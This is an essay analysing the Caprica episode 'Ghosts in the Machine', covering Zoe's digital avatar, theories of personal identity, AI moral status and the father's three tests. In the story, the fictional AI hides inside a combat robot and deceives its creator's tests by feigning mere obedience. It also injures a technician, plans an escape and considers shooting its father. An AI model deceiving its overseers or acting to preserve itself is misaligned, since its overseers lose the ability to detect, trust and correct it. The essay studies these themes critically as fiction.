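# "Ghosts in the Machine": the Caprica episode and Zoe Graystone's trapped avatar

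## The series, and how Zoe's avatar was made

The American channel Syfy first showed "Ghosts in the Machine", an episode of the science-fiction series *Caprica*, on 19 March 2010. In the episode, the inventor Daniel Graystone suspects that a digital copy of his dead daughter Zoe is hiding inside his prototype military robot, and he torments the robot to make her show herself. In a second plot, the lawyer Joseph Adama searches New Cap City, a violent virtual-reality game, for a copy of his own dead daughter, Tamara. Inverse's *15 Years Later, One Battlestar Origin Is Still Shockingly Dark* points out that the two daughters are the ghosts of the title.

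*Caprica* is a prequel to *Battlestar Galactica* (2003–2009), in which the surviving humans flee the Cylons, robots that humans built and that turned on them. It takes place 58 years earlier, on the leading planet of the Twelve Colonies, a peaceful group of worlds. According to Barr's online episode guide, *Caprica*, the writer Remi Aubuchon brought Universal an idea for a series about robots as slaves. The studio paired him with Ronald D. Moore, who was already thinking about a *Battlestar* prequel, and the two created the series. According to Jammer's Reviews, Moore pitched it as a prime-time soap, "a sci-fi Dallas". The invention of the Cylons would come out of the troubles of two families, and there would be no spaceship battles.

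### The bombing and the two fathers

Daniel (Eric Stoltz) made his fortune from the holoband, a headset that puts its wearer inside a shared virtual reality called V-world. Teenagers have hacked it to create their own spaces, which Daniel has never heard of. The pilot opens in one of them, the V-Club, where the crowd shoot each other for fun and cheer a human sacrifice. Zoe Graystone (Alessandra Torresani), a rebellious schoolgirl and brilliant programmer, watches with disgust. She, her boyfriend Ben Stark and her best friend Lacy Rand have come to believe in a single god, though their society worships many. They plan to run away to the neighboring planet of Gemenon.

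On Zoe's last evening at home, her mother Amanda, a surgeon, slaps her, and Zoe tells Amanda she will regret it for the rest of her life. The next day, Lacy loses her nerve on the station platform and stays behind. On the train, Zoe notices too late that Ben is wearing explosives. The blast kills about five hundred people, including Joseph Adama's wife Shannon and their daughter Tamara.

Joseph (Esai Morales) defends members of the Ha'la'tha, a crime syndicate of immigrants from the planet Tauron. He and Daniel, who have suffered the same loss, meet after a press conference on the bombing and sit together over coffee and cigarettes. Meanwhile, Lacy has put on Zoe's holoband and found a second Zoe, covered in blood, waiting in V-world. Daniel catches Lacy in his daughter's room, works out from Zoe's computer that something is going on, and eventually gets Lacy to take him in. He meets the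 copy and, while they talk over old memories, captures her program and removes it from V-world without asking her.

From then on, Daniel wants to give Zoe's copy a body. He needs a processor belonging to a rival, Tomas Vergis. Joseph's associates steal it for him, and in return Daniel makes Joseph a copy of Tamara. Daniel's attempt to load Zoe's copy into a robot appears to destroy her, so by the time of "Ghosts in the Machine" he wonders whether she is inside the robot.

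### A person assembled from records

Reviewers often described the avatar as a kind of upload. SFScope's *Everything is Connected* (2010) described Zoe as recording "her consciousness" into an avatar. Moore had tried to avoid this. In his commentary on the pilot, he calls it a key concept of the show that nobody has downloaded the original Zoe's mind. Viewers had seen mind downloads before, and he wanted a replica that existed at the same time as the living girl and came out of the traces she left. The commentary survives online as Battlestar Wiki's *Podcast:Caprica pilot*, a machine-made transcript with some muddled speaker labels.

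The first Zoe began by collecting those traces. She wrote a program that ScriptPhD's *Caprica (includes interview with head writer Jane Espenson)* calls "basically a search engine", and aimed it at herself. In the pilot's longest technical speech the avatar tells Daniel what it gathered, and the list includes synaptic scans, security cameras, test results, shopping records, talent shows and ball games. Moore, recalling the speech, adds parking tickets, CAT scans and birth control pills. The avatar also gives a figure for the information in a human brain. On the DVD it is 300 megabytes; for television, Barr notes, the producers changed it to about 100 terabytes, which he thinks a much better estimate. (At the first figure, Gizmodo's *Caprica Script Reveals How Many Brains You Can Store on an iPod* worked out, a mind takes up as much room as sixty songs.)

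The writers are vague about how a collection of records becomes someone who can hold a conversation. When Daniel asks whether Zoe hacked some emulation software, the avatar begins to say it was a combination of hacks, but he cuts her off. The director, Jeffrey Reiner, readily describes this as "a magical element", a moment of stealing fire from the gods. The avatar did not work properly at first. In the opening scene, it flickers into a wire-frame figure in the middle of the V-Club, and the original Zoe goes home to fix the fault.

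Zoe also tried to connect the copy to her own body. Gizmodo's *Caprica Script (And Clip) Include Orgies And Tangled Ethics* quotes a draft script in which the avatar attributes the blood on her to "a biofeedback protocol" meant to let her feel what Zoe felt as Zoe felt it. The avatar says the first Zoe never got it working exactly, but something came through when the bomb went off. The finished pilot keeps the idea. In the synopsis at Caprica Wiki's *Pilot*, the first Zoe had programmed the avatar to share her sensations, so the avatar felt her die.

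Zoe's program works differently from a brain scan, the usual route to a digital mind in fiction and philosophy. A scan would record which neurons connect to which and how strongly, and a computer would then run the copy. Nobody would need to know what the person believed or liked, because that would follow from the wiring. Zoe's program instead infers a person's mind from records of what they did, and different minds could fit the same records. Two girls with the same grades and shopping receipts can differ in everything they never wrote down or did in front of a camera, and the program has to guess whatever left no trace.

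Asked whether such ingredients make up an individual, Moore said that they might if there were enough of them and they were specific enough, since "we are the sum total of our behavior". But he also listed synaptic scans and other medical data, which brings back some brain scanning. A blunter objection in the online discussion *Caprica, uploading and gods* is that not enough is recorded about anyone, and that raw data of that kind do not amount to consciousness. The objection is strong when applied to real records, but it fails in the story because the writers made the inference succeed.

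In the draft script, Daniel makes Tamara's copy after her death by running Zoe's program on about 300 megabytes of her school, medical and DNA records. The copy has no biofeedback link to a living body, and nobody with Zoe's skill tunes the result, yet she wakes with Tamara's memories and believes she is Tamara. In the world of the series, then, records are enough to create such an avatar. In Zoe's case, the biofeedback link explains the avatar's blood and her memory of the bombing, but not why she is conscious.

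### Whether the avatar is Zoe

The avatar describes herself differently to different people. To Lacy she says, "I'm not a person. I know that. But I feel like one." With the first Zoe dead, she wonders what she is without her. She introduces herself as Zoe Graystone to Daniel, who is treating her as a program, and objects when he calls her a thing, but she does not dispute that his daughter is dead. Together, these answers form a fairly consistent position. She knows she is not the girl who died, but she claims the girl's name and memories and rejects the idea that her origins make her an object. The first Zoe had gone further. In a flashback to the avatar's creation, shown later in 2010, she tells the avatar, "You're a person with restricted movement, but you're still real", a line that the Los Angeles Times (2010) picked out as shedding light on them both.

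At first Daniel insists that Zoe is dead and refuses to argue with a digital image. A few scenes later he tells Joseph that the avatar is his daughter and that the only difference between the two Zoes is where they lived. He grants that she is a copy, but a perfect one, and quotes an axiom from his business: "A difference that makes no difference is no difference." The axiom doesn't specify whom the difference must matter to. Daniel may never be able to tell the two apart, but the first Zoe, who died on the train, easily could have.

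Joseph rejects the idea, saying that you can't copy a soul, and Daniel asks how he would know. Then Joseph meets Tamara's copy. She has become aware alone in a dark space, nothing feels real to her, and she panics because she can't feel her heart beating. He tears himself away and calls the thing an abomination, but he also keeps repeating that she couldn't feel her heart, which is a complaint on her behalf. Daniel answers that a copy is no more unnatural than an artificial limb, but this doesn't address her fear, since an artificial limb does not get frightened. By "Ghosts in the Machine", Joseph is risking his health and neglecting his son to find the copy he had wanted nothing to do with.

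Torresani, who played every version of Zoe, told the Los Angeles Times for its *'Caprica' countdown* (2010) that they were "based on the same idea" but "very, very different", and that people would be able to tell them apart. In another interview she called them one blank palette with different colors on it. Both remarks fit the way she plays them, as several people with a common starting point, though neither is a theory of identity.

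The psychological continuity account of personal identity would help Daniel. It goes back to John Locke, and Derek Parfit worked it out most fully in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On this account, a chain of overlapping mental connections makes someone today the same person as someone last year. These connections are memories of experiences, intentions carried out, and beliefs and traits that persist. Having the same body does not matter in itself. The avatar does well by this standard because she has Zoe's memories, temper and faith, and still means to get to Gemenon.

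However, it also matters how the connections came about. Parfit distinguished a narrow version of the account, which requires them to have their normal cause (a continuing brain), from versions that accept any reliable cause or any cause at all. The avatar fails the narrow test. Whether she passes the reliable-cause test depends on how reliable Zoe's program is, and reconstruction is at a disadvantage compared with scanning. Suppose the avatar remembers a talent show. If that memory comes from a recording, the program had to fill in what it was like to stand on the stage. It may have done so correctly, but the result would still be closer to a very good biographer's guess than to a memory that Zoe handed on.

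The objection from duplication is harder to answer. Bernard Williams gave its classic form in the 1950s. In his example, a man called Charles wakes up with all the memories and the character of Guy Fawkes, and we are tempted to say that he is Fawkes. But the same thing could also happen to his brother Robert. They cannot both be Fawkes, because they would then be one man, and they are two. Neither has a better claim than the other. So Charles was not Fawkes even when he was the only one, unless who Charles is can depend on what happens to his brother.

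*Caprica* shows a version of this in its first half hour. The evening before the bombing, the first Zoe visits the avatar in V-world. The avatar apologizes for breaking down in the club and begs not to go back on the floor, and the first Zoe agrees. Two people are having that conversation, and one has reason to fear something the other does not. If the avatar is not Zoe that evening, it is hard to see how an explosion somewhere else could make her Zoe the next day. She has also had her own experiences since she was created. The A.V. Club observed of the following episode that she holds memories both of her late creator and of her own time in the virtual world.

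Parfit accepted that continuity which branches cannot be identity, but drew the unexpected conclusion that identity is not what we should care about. He thought continuity itself matters in survival, and a copy can have that without being the same person. On this view, the first Zoe could have taken some comfort in the avatar when she saw the bomb, and Daniel is wrong to think he has his daughter back but not foolish to value what he has found. The duplication argument shows at most that the avatar is not the first Zoe. It does not lower the avatar's own standing, just as nobody thinks less of an identical twin for not being her sister.

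In 2010, the year the series aired, David Chalmers discussed nearly this case in his paper "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis". Besides the familiar kinds of uploading, in which a machine scans or gradually replaces a brain, he considered reconstructive uploading, in which a future superintelligence would rebuild a dead person from brain scans, recordings, writings and other people's testimony. He thought it raised much the same question as the other kinds, so anyone who counts an ordinary upload as survival has reason to count a good enough reconstruction too. He also set out the argument that counts against Daniel, which is that the upload is surely someone else if the original is still alive, and killing the original should not change who the upload is. Chalmers did not regard the matter as settled. His case for thinking that an upload would be conscious rests on its having the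 same functional organization as the brain, which records of behavior cannot guarantee. A reconstruction might match everything Zoe ever said while working quite differently inside.

People now build limited versions of such avatars. In 2016 the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda had a chatbot made from thousands of text messages by her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died the year before. Joon Sung Park and colleagues went further with living people in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then predicted each person's answers to a standard social survey 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Like the avatar, these systems use the traces a person leaves to respond as that person would, and like Tamara's copy, they can be made without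 the subject's consent. But such a model fills the gaps with what it has learned from millions of other people, and matching survey answers is little evidence that it has the person's private memories or feels anything. The avatar was upset in the V-Club before anyone had died, and asked not to be sent back. A bot that imitates a dead friend can produce the same words because the friend would have typed them.

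## Zoe hidden in the robot

Daniel's company has promised the government a combat robot, the U-87, but in the pilot the prototype fails a firing test. Daniel's deputy, Cyrus Xander, reports that Vergis has built the one part they lack, the metacognitive processor (MCP), a chip that would serve as the robot's brain. Joseph arranges to have it stolen. According to Battlestar Galactica Wiki's *Know Thy Enemy*, a synopsis of a later episode, Vergis enters his headquarters on the night of the theft and finds the MCP gone and two employees dead.

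Daniel discusses the transfer with the avatar in V-world, installs the MCP in the U-87 and loads her onto it. For a few minutes it seems to work. The robot calls him "Daddy", then collapses. (It was silent in the script and the first cut. The makers recall in the commentary at Battlestar Wiki that they came up with the word during editing.) When Daniel returns to V-world to look for the avatar, she has disappeared. He kept no backup, and the first Zoe's program is gone too, so he cannot make another and has reason to think he has lost his daughter twice.

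Daniel Graystone returns to the military contract with the same robot and chip. This time the U-87 shoots superbly, and the defense secretary gives him the contract. When asked the machine's name, Graystone calls it a Cylon, a "Cybernetic Lifeform Node". Soon afterwards the robot, with Zoe's memories intact, telephones Lacy.

### Why she stays silent

The next episode, "Rebirth" (29 January 2010), begins inside the avatar's head a month after the bombing. Scenes from the first Zoe's life run together with the avatar's time in V-world and the robot's weapons tests. The avatar calls Lacy at school to say she is losing track of time and dreaming of both lives. Lacy offers to tell their teacher, Sister Clarice, who is secretly a monotheist too. The avatar refuses. According to Battlestar Wiki's *Rebirth*, she believes her only control is that no one knows she exists.

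The avatar has good reason to distrust Daniel, who took her out of V-world without asking and put her in a weapon. Gizmodo's *Caprica Takes Us Inside The Tragedy Of Robot Consciousness* acknowledged this but questioned why she did not turn to the first Zoe's religious allies, or to the people waiting for her on Gemenon. "Rebirth" does not explain why. Later events suggest that her caution is sound, because Clarice, who regards the avatar as a way to everlasting life, has her husbands search for her in data stolen from Daniel's computer.

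To keep her secret, the avatar has to behave like equipment. Two of Daniel's technicians, Philomon and Drew, look after the U-87. Philomon calls the robot "she" and patiently gives it spoken commands, which the avatar obeys. Drew considers it just a tool. He loses patience with the tests, straps the robot down by force and jokes to Philomon that "she likes it rough". The avatar hears the joke and feels the straps but does nothing. On the drive to Daniel's house, she starts breaking out of her crate, until Philomon calms the robot by talking to it and removes its chip. In the lab there, Drew starts repairing its damaged face by hand, though Philomon wants to run a diagnostic first. As the tool reaches her face, the avatar reacts and takes off the end of Drew's finger.

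Amanda comes down to the lab to see Daniel and calls the robot a monster, unaware that Zoe is inside it, listening.

The avatar tells only Lacy what all this is like. She summons Lacy to the house and waits in Zoe's old bedroom, where the bed collapses under the robot's weight. She tells Lacy about the orders, the man she hurt and her mother's remark, and asks, "Do I look male to you?" She feels like three beings in one body: Zoe, the avatar and the robot. Lacy calls this a trinity, a comparison that irritated several reviewers. In an online exchange with Winston and Jenkins in *Capricology*, the astronomer Salman Hameed complained that the scene used a sledgehammer where it needed a scalpel.

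The avatar can still enter V-world, where she has her own face and can move freely. She meets Lacy there and begins dating Philomon, who does not know that the girl he kisses is the robot he works on. She hopes he will let the U-87 out of the lab. Lacy's job is to get it to Gemenon. By "The Imperfections of Memory" (12 March), Lacy has decided to join the Soldiers of the One, the group behind the train bombing, because its local leader will not help an outsider. The avatar, who treats Zoe's memories and grievance as her own, accuses Lacy of letting her down again. Lacy replies that it was the original Zoe who wanted her on that train, implying that she owes the avatar a fresh start and has not failed her yet.

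### Why only one U-87 works

Daniel has a contract for 100,000 robots but only one that works. When his engineers put its chip into other U-87s, they get what Xander calls morons. The writers needed the engineers to give a sensible but wrong explanation for this, and they got one from Malcolm MacIver, a robotics engineer at Northwestern University. Northwestern Magazine's *Robotics Guru Gives Hollywood a Hand* (2010) reports that the producers sent him every script, and that he brainstormed with the writers, adjusted dialogue and checked for accuracy.

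In the ScriptPhD interview *Engineering Professor and Caprica Science Consultant Malcolm MacIver*, MacIver gives two explanations for why the chip works in only one robot. The real reason is that only that robot has Zoe in it. The cover explanation, which Philomon offers Daniel in "Rebirth", is that the chip has passed some of its control to processors elsewhere in the robot's body and so has become tied to that body.

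MacIver took the idea from the way animals walk. Circuits in the spinal cord can handle most of the timing of the leg muscles alone, so the brain does not time each one. He mentions but does not describe some old experiments on animals that had little left above the spinal cord. In one famous experiment of this kind, in 1966, the Soviet physiologists Shik, Severin and Orlovsky removed the upper part of cats' brains, set the cats on a treadmill and passed a weak current into the brainstem. The cats walked, and with more current they trotted and then galloped. The signal from the brainstem did little more than start the movement and speed it up, and the spinal cord produced the steps.

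Engineers have built robots on similar lines. MacIver cites Rodney Brooks, whose "subsumption architecture" of the 1980s has no central planner. Each layer connects sensors to motors and handles one simple behavior, such as avoiding obstacles. A higher layer, such as exploring, can override the lower ones but need not manage their details. If the U-87's chip has come to rely on its limbs in this way, then in a new body it sends a "walk" command that the legs have not been trained to carry out.

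The cover explanation may be partly true. Zoe's presence explains why a new chip would fail, but the engineers also move her own chip from robot to robot. If all of her were on that chip, she should wake up in any robot they put it in. Either she deliberately stays inactive in every body but one, which would be an odd way to avoid attention, or part of what she needs to function is now in the first body. The series never establishes which is true.

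Distributed control alone would not prevent mass production, though, because engineers could copy the limb processors along with the chip. In "The Imperfections of Memory", Philomon gets a better theory from the avatar. During their date she talks about programs that grow instead of following a design, and about letting a robot out into the world to explore and learn, which she wants because she is trapped in one. Philomon then tells Daniel that the MCP may be "generative" and partly analog, and therefore impossible to copy like a digital program. A digital program can be copied exactly because every element is a one or a zero, but an analog circuit holds continuous values that can only be measured approximately.

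Battlestar Wiki's *The Imperfections of Memory* objects that the avatar is herself supposed to be a perfect copy, so it should be possible to copy her again. But a mind that the first Zoe's program built from records could well be impossible to duplicate once it is running on this kind of hardware.

Computer scientists have since taken up Philomon's idea. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton called it "mortal computation". A network that learns to exploit the quirks of its own analog circuits could run on very little power, but what it has learned would be useless on any other device and would die with the hardware. A second device would have to learn from the first. Today's language models, by contrast, run as identical copies on thousands of machines at once. The avatar is mortal in Hinton's sense, which gives her some protection because Daniel cannot make 100,000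 copies of her and cannot risk scrapping the only robot that works.

### A girl in a war machine's body

Torresani told ScriptPhD at Comic-Con that she had expected only to voice the robot. Instead, the series cuts between the computer-generated U-87 that the other characters see and Torresani standing in its place, strapped down or shut in a crate. Slant Magazine's *Caprica Recap* of "Rebirth" liked the device and supposed that it also saved money on effects. According to the fan blog post *Another report from the Caprica panel* (2010), however, producer David Eick told critics that these scenes were very taxing for the production, but that an animated robot could convey only so much emotion and leaving Torresani out would have been cheating.

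*Representations of Posthuman Women in Contemporary Science Fiction Television*, Belton's (2019) doctoral thesis on female characters who are part technology, is the closest study of these scenes. She points out that the figures' positions stay consistent from shot to shot, so the audience reads girl and robot as one body in one place. In a later scene, Daniel makes eye contact with both Torresani and the robot, although he can see only the robot. Belton interprets this as treating the two as equals, with neither a disguise for the other.

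The technique also shows viewers what Lacy is the only character to know. They can tell that the U-87 feels the straps because they see a girl wince, whereas Drew sees only a machine that has stopped moving. His treatment of it is ugly to watch, but few technicians would infer from the same evidence that a teenager was inside.

Belton uses the avatar to argue against patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information which could run on any suitable machine. Her best evidence is that the chip works in only one robot, which she takes to show that even a mind that began as software has become inseparable from a particular body. She also notes that the U-87 was clumsy until the avatar was in it. This is a fair reading of "Rebirth", but the V-world scenes count against her argument. There the avatar has a different body, or none, and keeps the same memories, plans and temper. The story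 supports a weaker claim, that the avatar's body matters a great deal to how her life goes.

The robot body matters to the avatar's sense of being a girl. Gizmodo's reviewer found some of her troubles strikingly ordinary, since many teenage girls feel awkward, cut off from their bodies and constantly judged. Belton puts more emphasis on ownership. Daniel has power over the avatar as both the robot's owner and her father, and she resents him in both roles. The body is partly Zoe's work, though, as the series later reveals that Daniel based the Cylons on her childhood drawings.

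### Whether the avatar can be wronged

ScriptPhD asked MacIver what separates a very capable robot from an actual being. He warned that he was vastly oversimplifying, and offered two marks.

The first mark comes from the philosopher Ian Hacking, with whom MacIver had studied. Unlike a rock, a person can be changed by being classified, because people know what others call them and come to see themselves differently. MacIver's example is the label "child abuser", which changes how people given that label are treated and how they think of themselves. The second mark is an interest in one's own continued survival. A being with such an interest can be harmed, and so may have what MacIver calls "moral worthiness" and other writers call moral status. This means that its interests count for their own sake and that others can wrong it, which they can't do to a rock, even by dynamiting it.

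The avatar meets the first mark easily. The blog Cultural Learnings observed in its review of "Rebirth" that she is a monster to her mother, a tool to one technician and something special to the other, and can hardly reconcile these views with who she knows she is. Amanda's word "monster" stays with her for the rest of the episode, and the technicians' argument over "she" and "it" presumably prompts her question to Lacy. She also meets the second mark, at least in her behavior. She fights her way out of the crate, defends her face, guards her secret and plans an escape.

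But self-preserving behavior need not involve any experience. A bacterium swims away from poison, and a programmer could write a few lines of code that copy themselves to another disk whenever someone tries to delete them. Neither gives us much reason to think anything is suffering. MacIver's argument depends mostly on his phrase a "sense" of self-interest. A being that really has such a sense already has a point of view, and its behavior is only a clue to that. The mark can also exclude beings that can be hurt, such as a person who has stopped wanting to live. His first mark has a similar problem, because a chatbot trained on what people write about chatbots will also change with its label, whether or not it minds.

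Researchers now have much the same argument about real systems. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), the philosopher Jonathan Birch warns that millions of users may see a friend in a program that only imitates one, but also that a truly conscious AI might be too alien for anyone to recognize. He gives little weight to a language model's claims to have feelings, because it learns from human writing. In *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems* (2025), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues therefore look inside the system for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a shared workspace that makes information available to the whole system. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that this will be enough. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive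 and on the constant work a body does to keep itself going. That is close to MacIver's second mark, but it would exclude the avatar, whose robot has no metabolism to maintain. Some developers have begun to plan for the possibility that they are wrong about their own systems. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 leaves the models' moral status open, but treats the question as serious enough to justify some care.

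Caution of that sort would have cost Drew very little. He could have run the diagnostic that Philomon asked for.

### The clues

Daniel starts to suspect the truth in "The Imperfections of Memory". The first clue comes from his rival Vergis, who walks into Daniel's box at a sports arena and tells him that the stolen MCP never worked. Xander thinks this changes nothing, since the company is still short of money. Daniel thinks Vergis has given away an advantage by revealing that he does not know about the working robot. Slant Magazine's *Caprica Recap* of the episode draws the further inference that if the chip fails for Vergis but works for Daniel, the chip may not be what makes the robot work. Vergis has good reason to lie, but his claim fits what Daniel's engineers have found with every other U-87.

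Philomon then brings him the theory of a generative chip. Daniel sends him home for lack of evidence but keeps thinking about it alone in the lab. If nobody can copy what is in the robot, something happened to this one that did not happen to the others, and Daniel knows that he tried to load Zoe's avatar into it.

The last clue is the family dog, Caesar. He already settled at the robot's feet in "Rebirth", which Diane Winston, in the exchange with Hameed and colleagues, took as proof that he knew Zoe, since animals don't lie, "at least not on television". Now he brings the U-87 a toy to play fetch. The avatar tries to shoo him away without moving too much, and he whimpers and barks. This is poor evidence, since dogs will pester anyone who might throw something. But Caesar behaves as if he knows the robot, and Daniel has spent the day wondering what is different about it. He walks over, looks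 into its red eye and whispers, "Zoe."

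## The episode: Daniel's three tests

Michael Taylor wrote "Ghosts in the Machine" and Wayne Rose directed it. Wiki Caprica's *Ghosts in the Machine* puts the episode's American audience at 1.23 million. The fan site Caprica TV (2010) reported 1.3 million, 18 percent more than the week before and the most since the show's second week.

The title, as Barr points out in *Ghosts in the Machine*, plays on a phrase of the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle attacked René Descartes's picture of a person as a physical body with a separate, non-physical mind inside it, which he mocked as a ghost in a machine. He thought this picture rested on a category mistake. He compared it to the mistake of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and playing fields and then asks where the university is. The visitor wrongly expects the university to be another building,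 and Ryle thought Descartes was similarly wrong to treat the mind as another part of a person. For Ryle, calling someone clever or frightened describes how they act and how they would act in other circumstances.

Ryle could argue that the avatar is hidden only from Daniel. She looks like a counterexample to his view because she is inside the robot and its behavior seems to give no sign of her. But she argues with Lacy in V-world, and she would behave quite differently in the lab if she trusted her father. Daniel sees a small, carefully managed part of what she does. To find her, he has to create circumstances in which she will do something an empty robot would not.

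### The gun and the house fire

Daniel switches on the U-87 in his home lab and asks the avatar for a sign. She gives none, but the robot looks at him when he orders it to. He accuses her of giving him "the Cylon treatment", a pun that Teresa Jusino enjoyed in Reactor's *Caprica S1, Ep 8* (2010).

Daniel then makes the robot assemble and strip a gun while he tries to upset the avatar inside it. He smokes, which Zoe hated, and tells the robot why she hated it. When she was five, a fire that started in his home lab burned down the house while she was trapped in the attic. He heard her screaming, and calls it the longest seven minutes of his life. WormholeRiders' *2010 Caprica*, the most detailed account of these scenes, suggests that this memory also explains the avatar's panic in the crate in "Rebirth".

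Daniel expects the story to make her falter, but the robot's hands keep working. Then his lighter fails and he strikes a match, which burns down to his fingers. He cries out, and the robot pauses briefly, then carries on. WormholeRiders believed he burned himself on purpose. Daniel takes the pause as a "tell" and concludes that his daughter is in the robot.

In V-world, the avatar is furious. According to Slant Magazine, she hates being ordered around like property, but she also responds when Daniel tries to reach her in a more human way. Lacy asks whether she should let him know. The avatar refuses because she thinks he lied to her about the robot, put her in it to save his military contract and would use her again. "Business first, same old daddy," she says. She understands that he wants a reaction and decides that she must just be the robot. Lacy wonders whether she can still do that.

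### The ring of fire

Daniel takes the robot outside and says he knows Zoe is in there. He tells her he loves her, whatever she has done and whatever she is. She doesn't answer, and he pours gasoline in a circle around the robot. He tells his daughter that four steps will take her clear of the fire. Then he orders the U-87 to stay where it is and drops his cigarette into the fuel.

Daniel expects an empty robot to obey the order and a terrified girl to break it. The avatar has inherited the first Zoe's fear, as the test assumes, and the audience sees her in the flames, breathing much too fast. The robot moves one hand slightly, though WormholeRiders doubted that Daniel noticed, and otherwise stands still until the fire burns out. Barr found a sequel to the scene in *The Caprican*, the fictional newspaper that accompanied the series. In it, a neighbor across the bay reports a fire on the Graystones'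 land and a gigantic lawn statue that was gone later in the day.

Torresani had to play all this without speaking. According to Grbic (2010), in *Comic-Con 2010*, scenes like this one were the hardest part of the role for her. On set, the other actors spoke to a seven-foot green pole that stood in for the robot. The A.V. Club was amazed at how much she could convey with only her face, and Jusino thought it her best performance so far.

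FlickFilosopher's *'Caprica' blogging* suggests that the avatar may have got through the fire because the robot's body could not feel the heat. If so, she had to master a memory rather than pain. That would still be frightening, but a person can sometimes hold still through fear when she knows nothing will hurt her. Daniel gets no clear answer from the fire and decides on one more test.

### The order to shoot the dog

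Back in the lab, a tired Daniel puts a gun in the robot's hand and orders it to shoot Caesar, the family dog, whose behavior had helped make him suspicious. He has secretly loaded the gun with blanks and expects Zoe, who loved the dog, to refuse. A reader of Jusino's review compared Caesar to Argos, the old dog in the *Odyssey* who recognizes Odysseus in disguise.

The robot fires, and the dog flinches. Daniel, in tears, tells the U-87 that it did not miss and that the gun held only blanks, then orders it to shut down for the night. He now believes his daughter is not in the robot. He pours himself a drink and watches home videos of her, and Slant Magazine takes this as the point where he finally begins to mourn.

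In the last scene, the avatar tells Lacy in V-world that the robot knew from the gun's weight that it held blanks, then corrects herself and says that she knew. A few weeks earlier she had felt like three beings in one body, but now she counts the robot's senses as her own. She says she might have shot her father if the bullets had been real, and begs Lacy to get her out before she does something she will regret. Arthur Koestler's use of Ryle's phrase suits this scene better than Ryle's own. Koestler borrowed it for *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967), a book about primitive parts of the brain overriding the rest with anger and hate.

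Another of Jusino's readers was relieved and inferred that the avatar would never have killed Caesar. That is probably right, although the avatar talks only about what she might have done to Daniel. The A.V. Club noted that some viewers missed the conversation because their recorders stopped a minute early. Those viewers had good reason to think she had been willing to kill her dog.

### Joseph at Mysteries

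The episode keeps cutting to Joseph, who is looking for Tamara's copy in New Cap City. His guide, Emmanuelle, admits only that someone is paying her to help him. The next episode reveals that she is his assistant, Evelyn. She gives him amp, a hack that bypasses the holoband's safety limits to sharpen his senses and reflexes. In the game's version of the Adamas' home they find an addict, who knows Tamara as "the dead girl" and sends them to a nightclub called Mysteries. A gang bursts in and Joseph can't bring himself to shoot, although the only consequence for players who die there is that they can't return to the game. Emmanuelle kills the whole gang and sends him away until he learns not to hesitate. He asks his brother Sam, an enforcer for the Ha'la'tha, what he thinks about when he kills someone. Sam answers that he tells himself they are targets, not people, and it becomes a game.

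At Mysteries the host, a drag performer called Cerberus, pulls Joseph on stage for a riddle. Cerberus says that the gods overthrew the Titans and that humans later overthrew the gods, then asks, if Man now "visits his sins upon his children, how shall he be repaid?" Joseph can't answer, and the staff throw him out. The episode doesn't give the answer either. Barr thinks it is that the children will overthrow Man in turn, and that in this story the children are the Cylons. WormholeRiders traces the wording to a speech in *Battlestar Galactica* by Joseph's son William, who says that people still visit their sins upon their children and refuse to take responsibility for what they did with the Cylons.

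Outside, Joseph notices a letter T drawn the way Tamara used to draw it. He takes a double dose of amp, goes back in and shoots his way through the club, but learns that she has already left. Her mark covers the walls of the street behind the club. Emmanuelle suggests that his daughter has found a home and that he should perhaps return to his.

Jusino argues that Joseph, who seemed the gentler of the two fathers, changes more than Daniel does. At the start of the episode he can't shoot a figure in a game, and by the end he shoots a roomful of them. The people behind those figures can take off their headsets and leave, but Tamara's copy has no body to return to. She makes no effort to pass for a program, but Slant Magazine notes that the players take her invulnerability as proof that she is part of the game, so they don't believe she is Joseph's daughter.

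### What Daniel could learn from obedience

The robot would obey Daniel if his daughter were gone, but it might also obey if she were there and determined to hide. How much he can learn from the shot therefore depends on how likely she would be to fire if she were there. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this precise. The numbers that follow are only illustrative.

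Suppose Daniel is 80 percent sure that the avatar is in the robot. An empty robot would always fire when ordered to, but the avatar would fire at her own dog only 10 percent of the time. In 100 such situations, she would be present in 80 and fire in 8 of them, and the empty robot would fire in all of the other 20. Since 8 of the 28 shots would be hers, Daniel should think it about 29 percent likely that she is there after he hears the gun go off. That drop from 80 percent gives him good reason to lose hope.

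If she can tell the gun holds blanks, and so would fire 90 percent of the time, she accounts for 72 shots and the empty robot still accounts for 20. The probability that she is there is then 72 out of 92, or about 78 percent, almost where Daniel started. If he thought she had an even chance of noticing the blanks, he should end up at about 67 percent. He gives up because he never considers that she might notice the blanks.

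This was the only thing in the episode that Jusino found unconvincing. Daniel built the robot, so he should have known that it could detect blanks and that the avatar could use its abilities. She wondered whether he was trying anything out of desperation, but found that hard to believe of a man who is "all science all the time". Her objection is a good one, because the bullet makes up more than half the weight of an ordinary 9-millimeter cartridge, and Daniel has just had the robot taking guns apart and putting them together, so it could have noticed that the gun was too light. A little extra weight in the magazine might have hidden the difference. Still, the mistake is in character. He plans every test around the girl he remembers, with her fear of fire and her love of the dog, and forgets that she now has a combat robot's senses.

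Henry Jenkins, who discussed the series online with Hameed and colleagues, saw the same contest from the avatar's side. Daniel tries to control her by using what he knows about her, and she survives by relying on what the machine knows. Jenkins compared the tests with the Voight-Kampff test in Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* and the film *Blade Runner*, which is meant to tell humans from androids by their empathy. He had always liked the test's ambiguity, because the humans in those stories have lost much of the empathy they are testing for.

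The Voight-Kampff test also differs in practice, because the examiner describes upsetting scenes and measures reactions that the subject can't easily control, such as a blush or a widening pupil. Daniel's fire and his order to shoot both test a choice that the avatar has already made. He came closest to a proper test with the burned finger, where she reacted before she could think. But a combat robot might well pause at any sudden cry, and Daniel never checks whether this one would.

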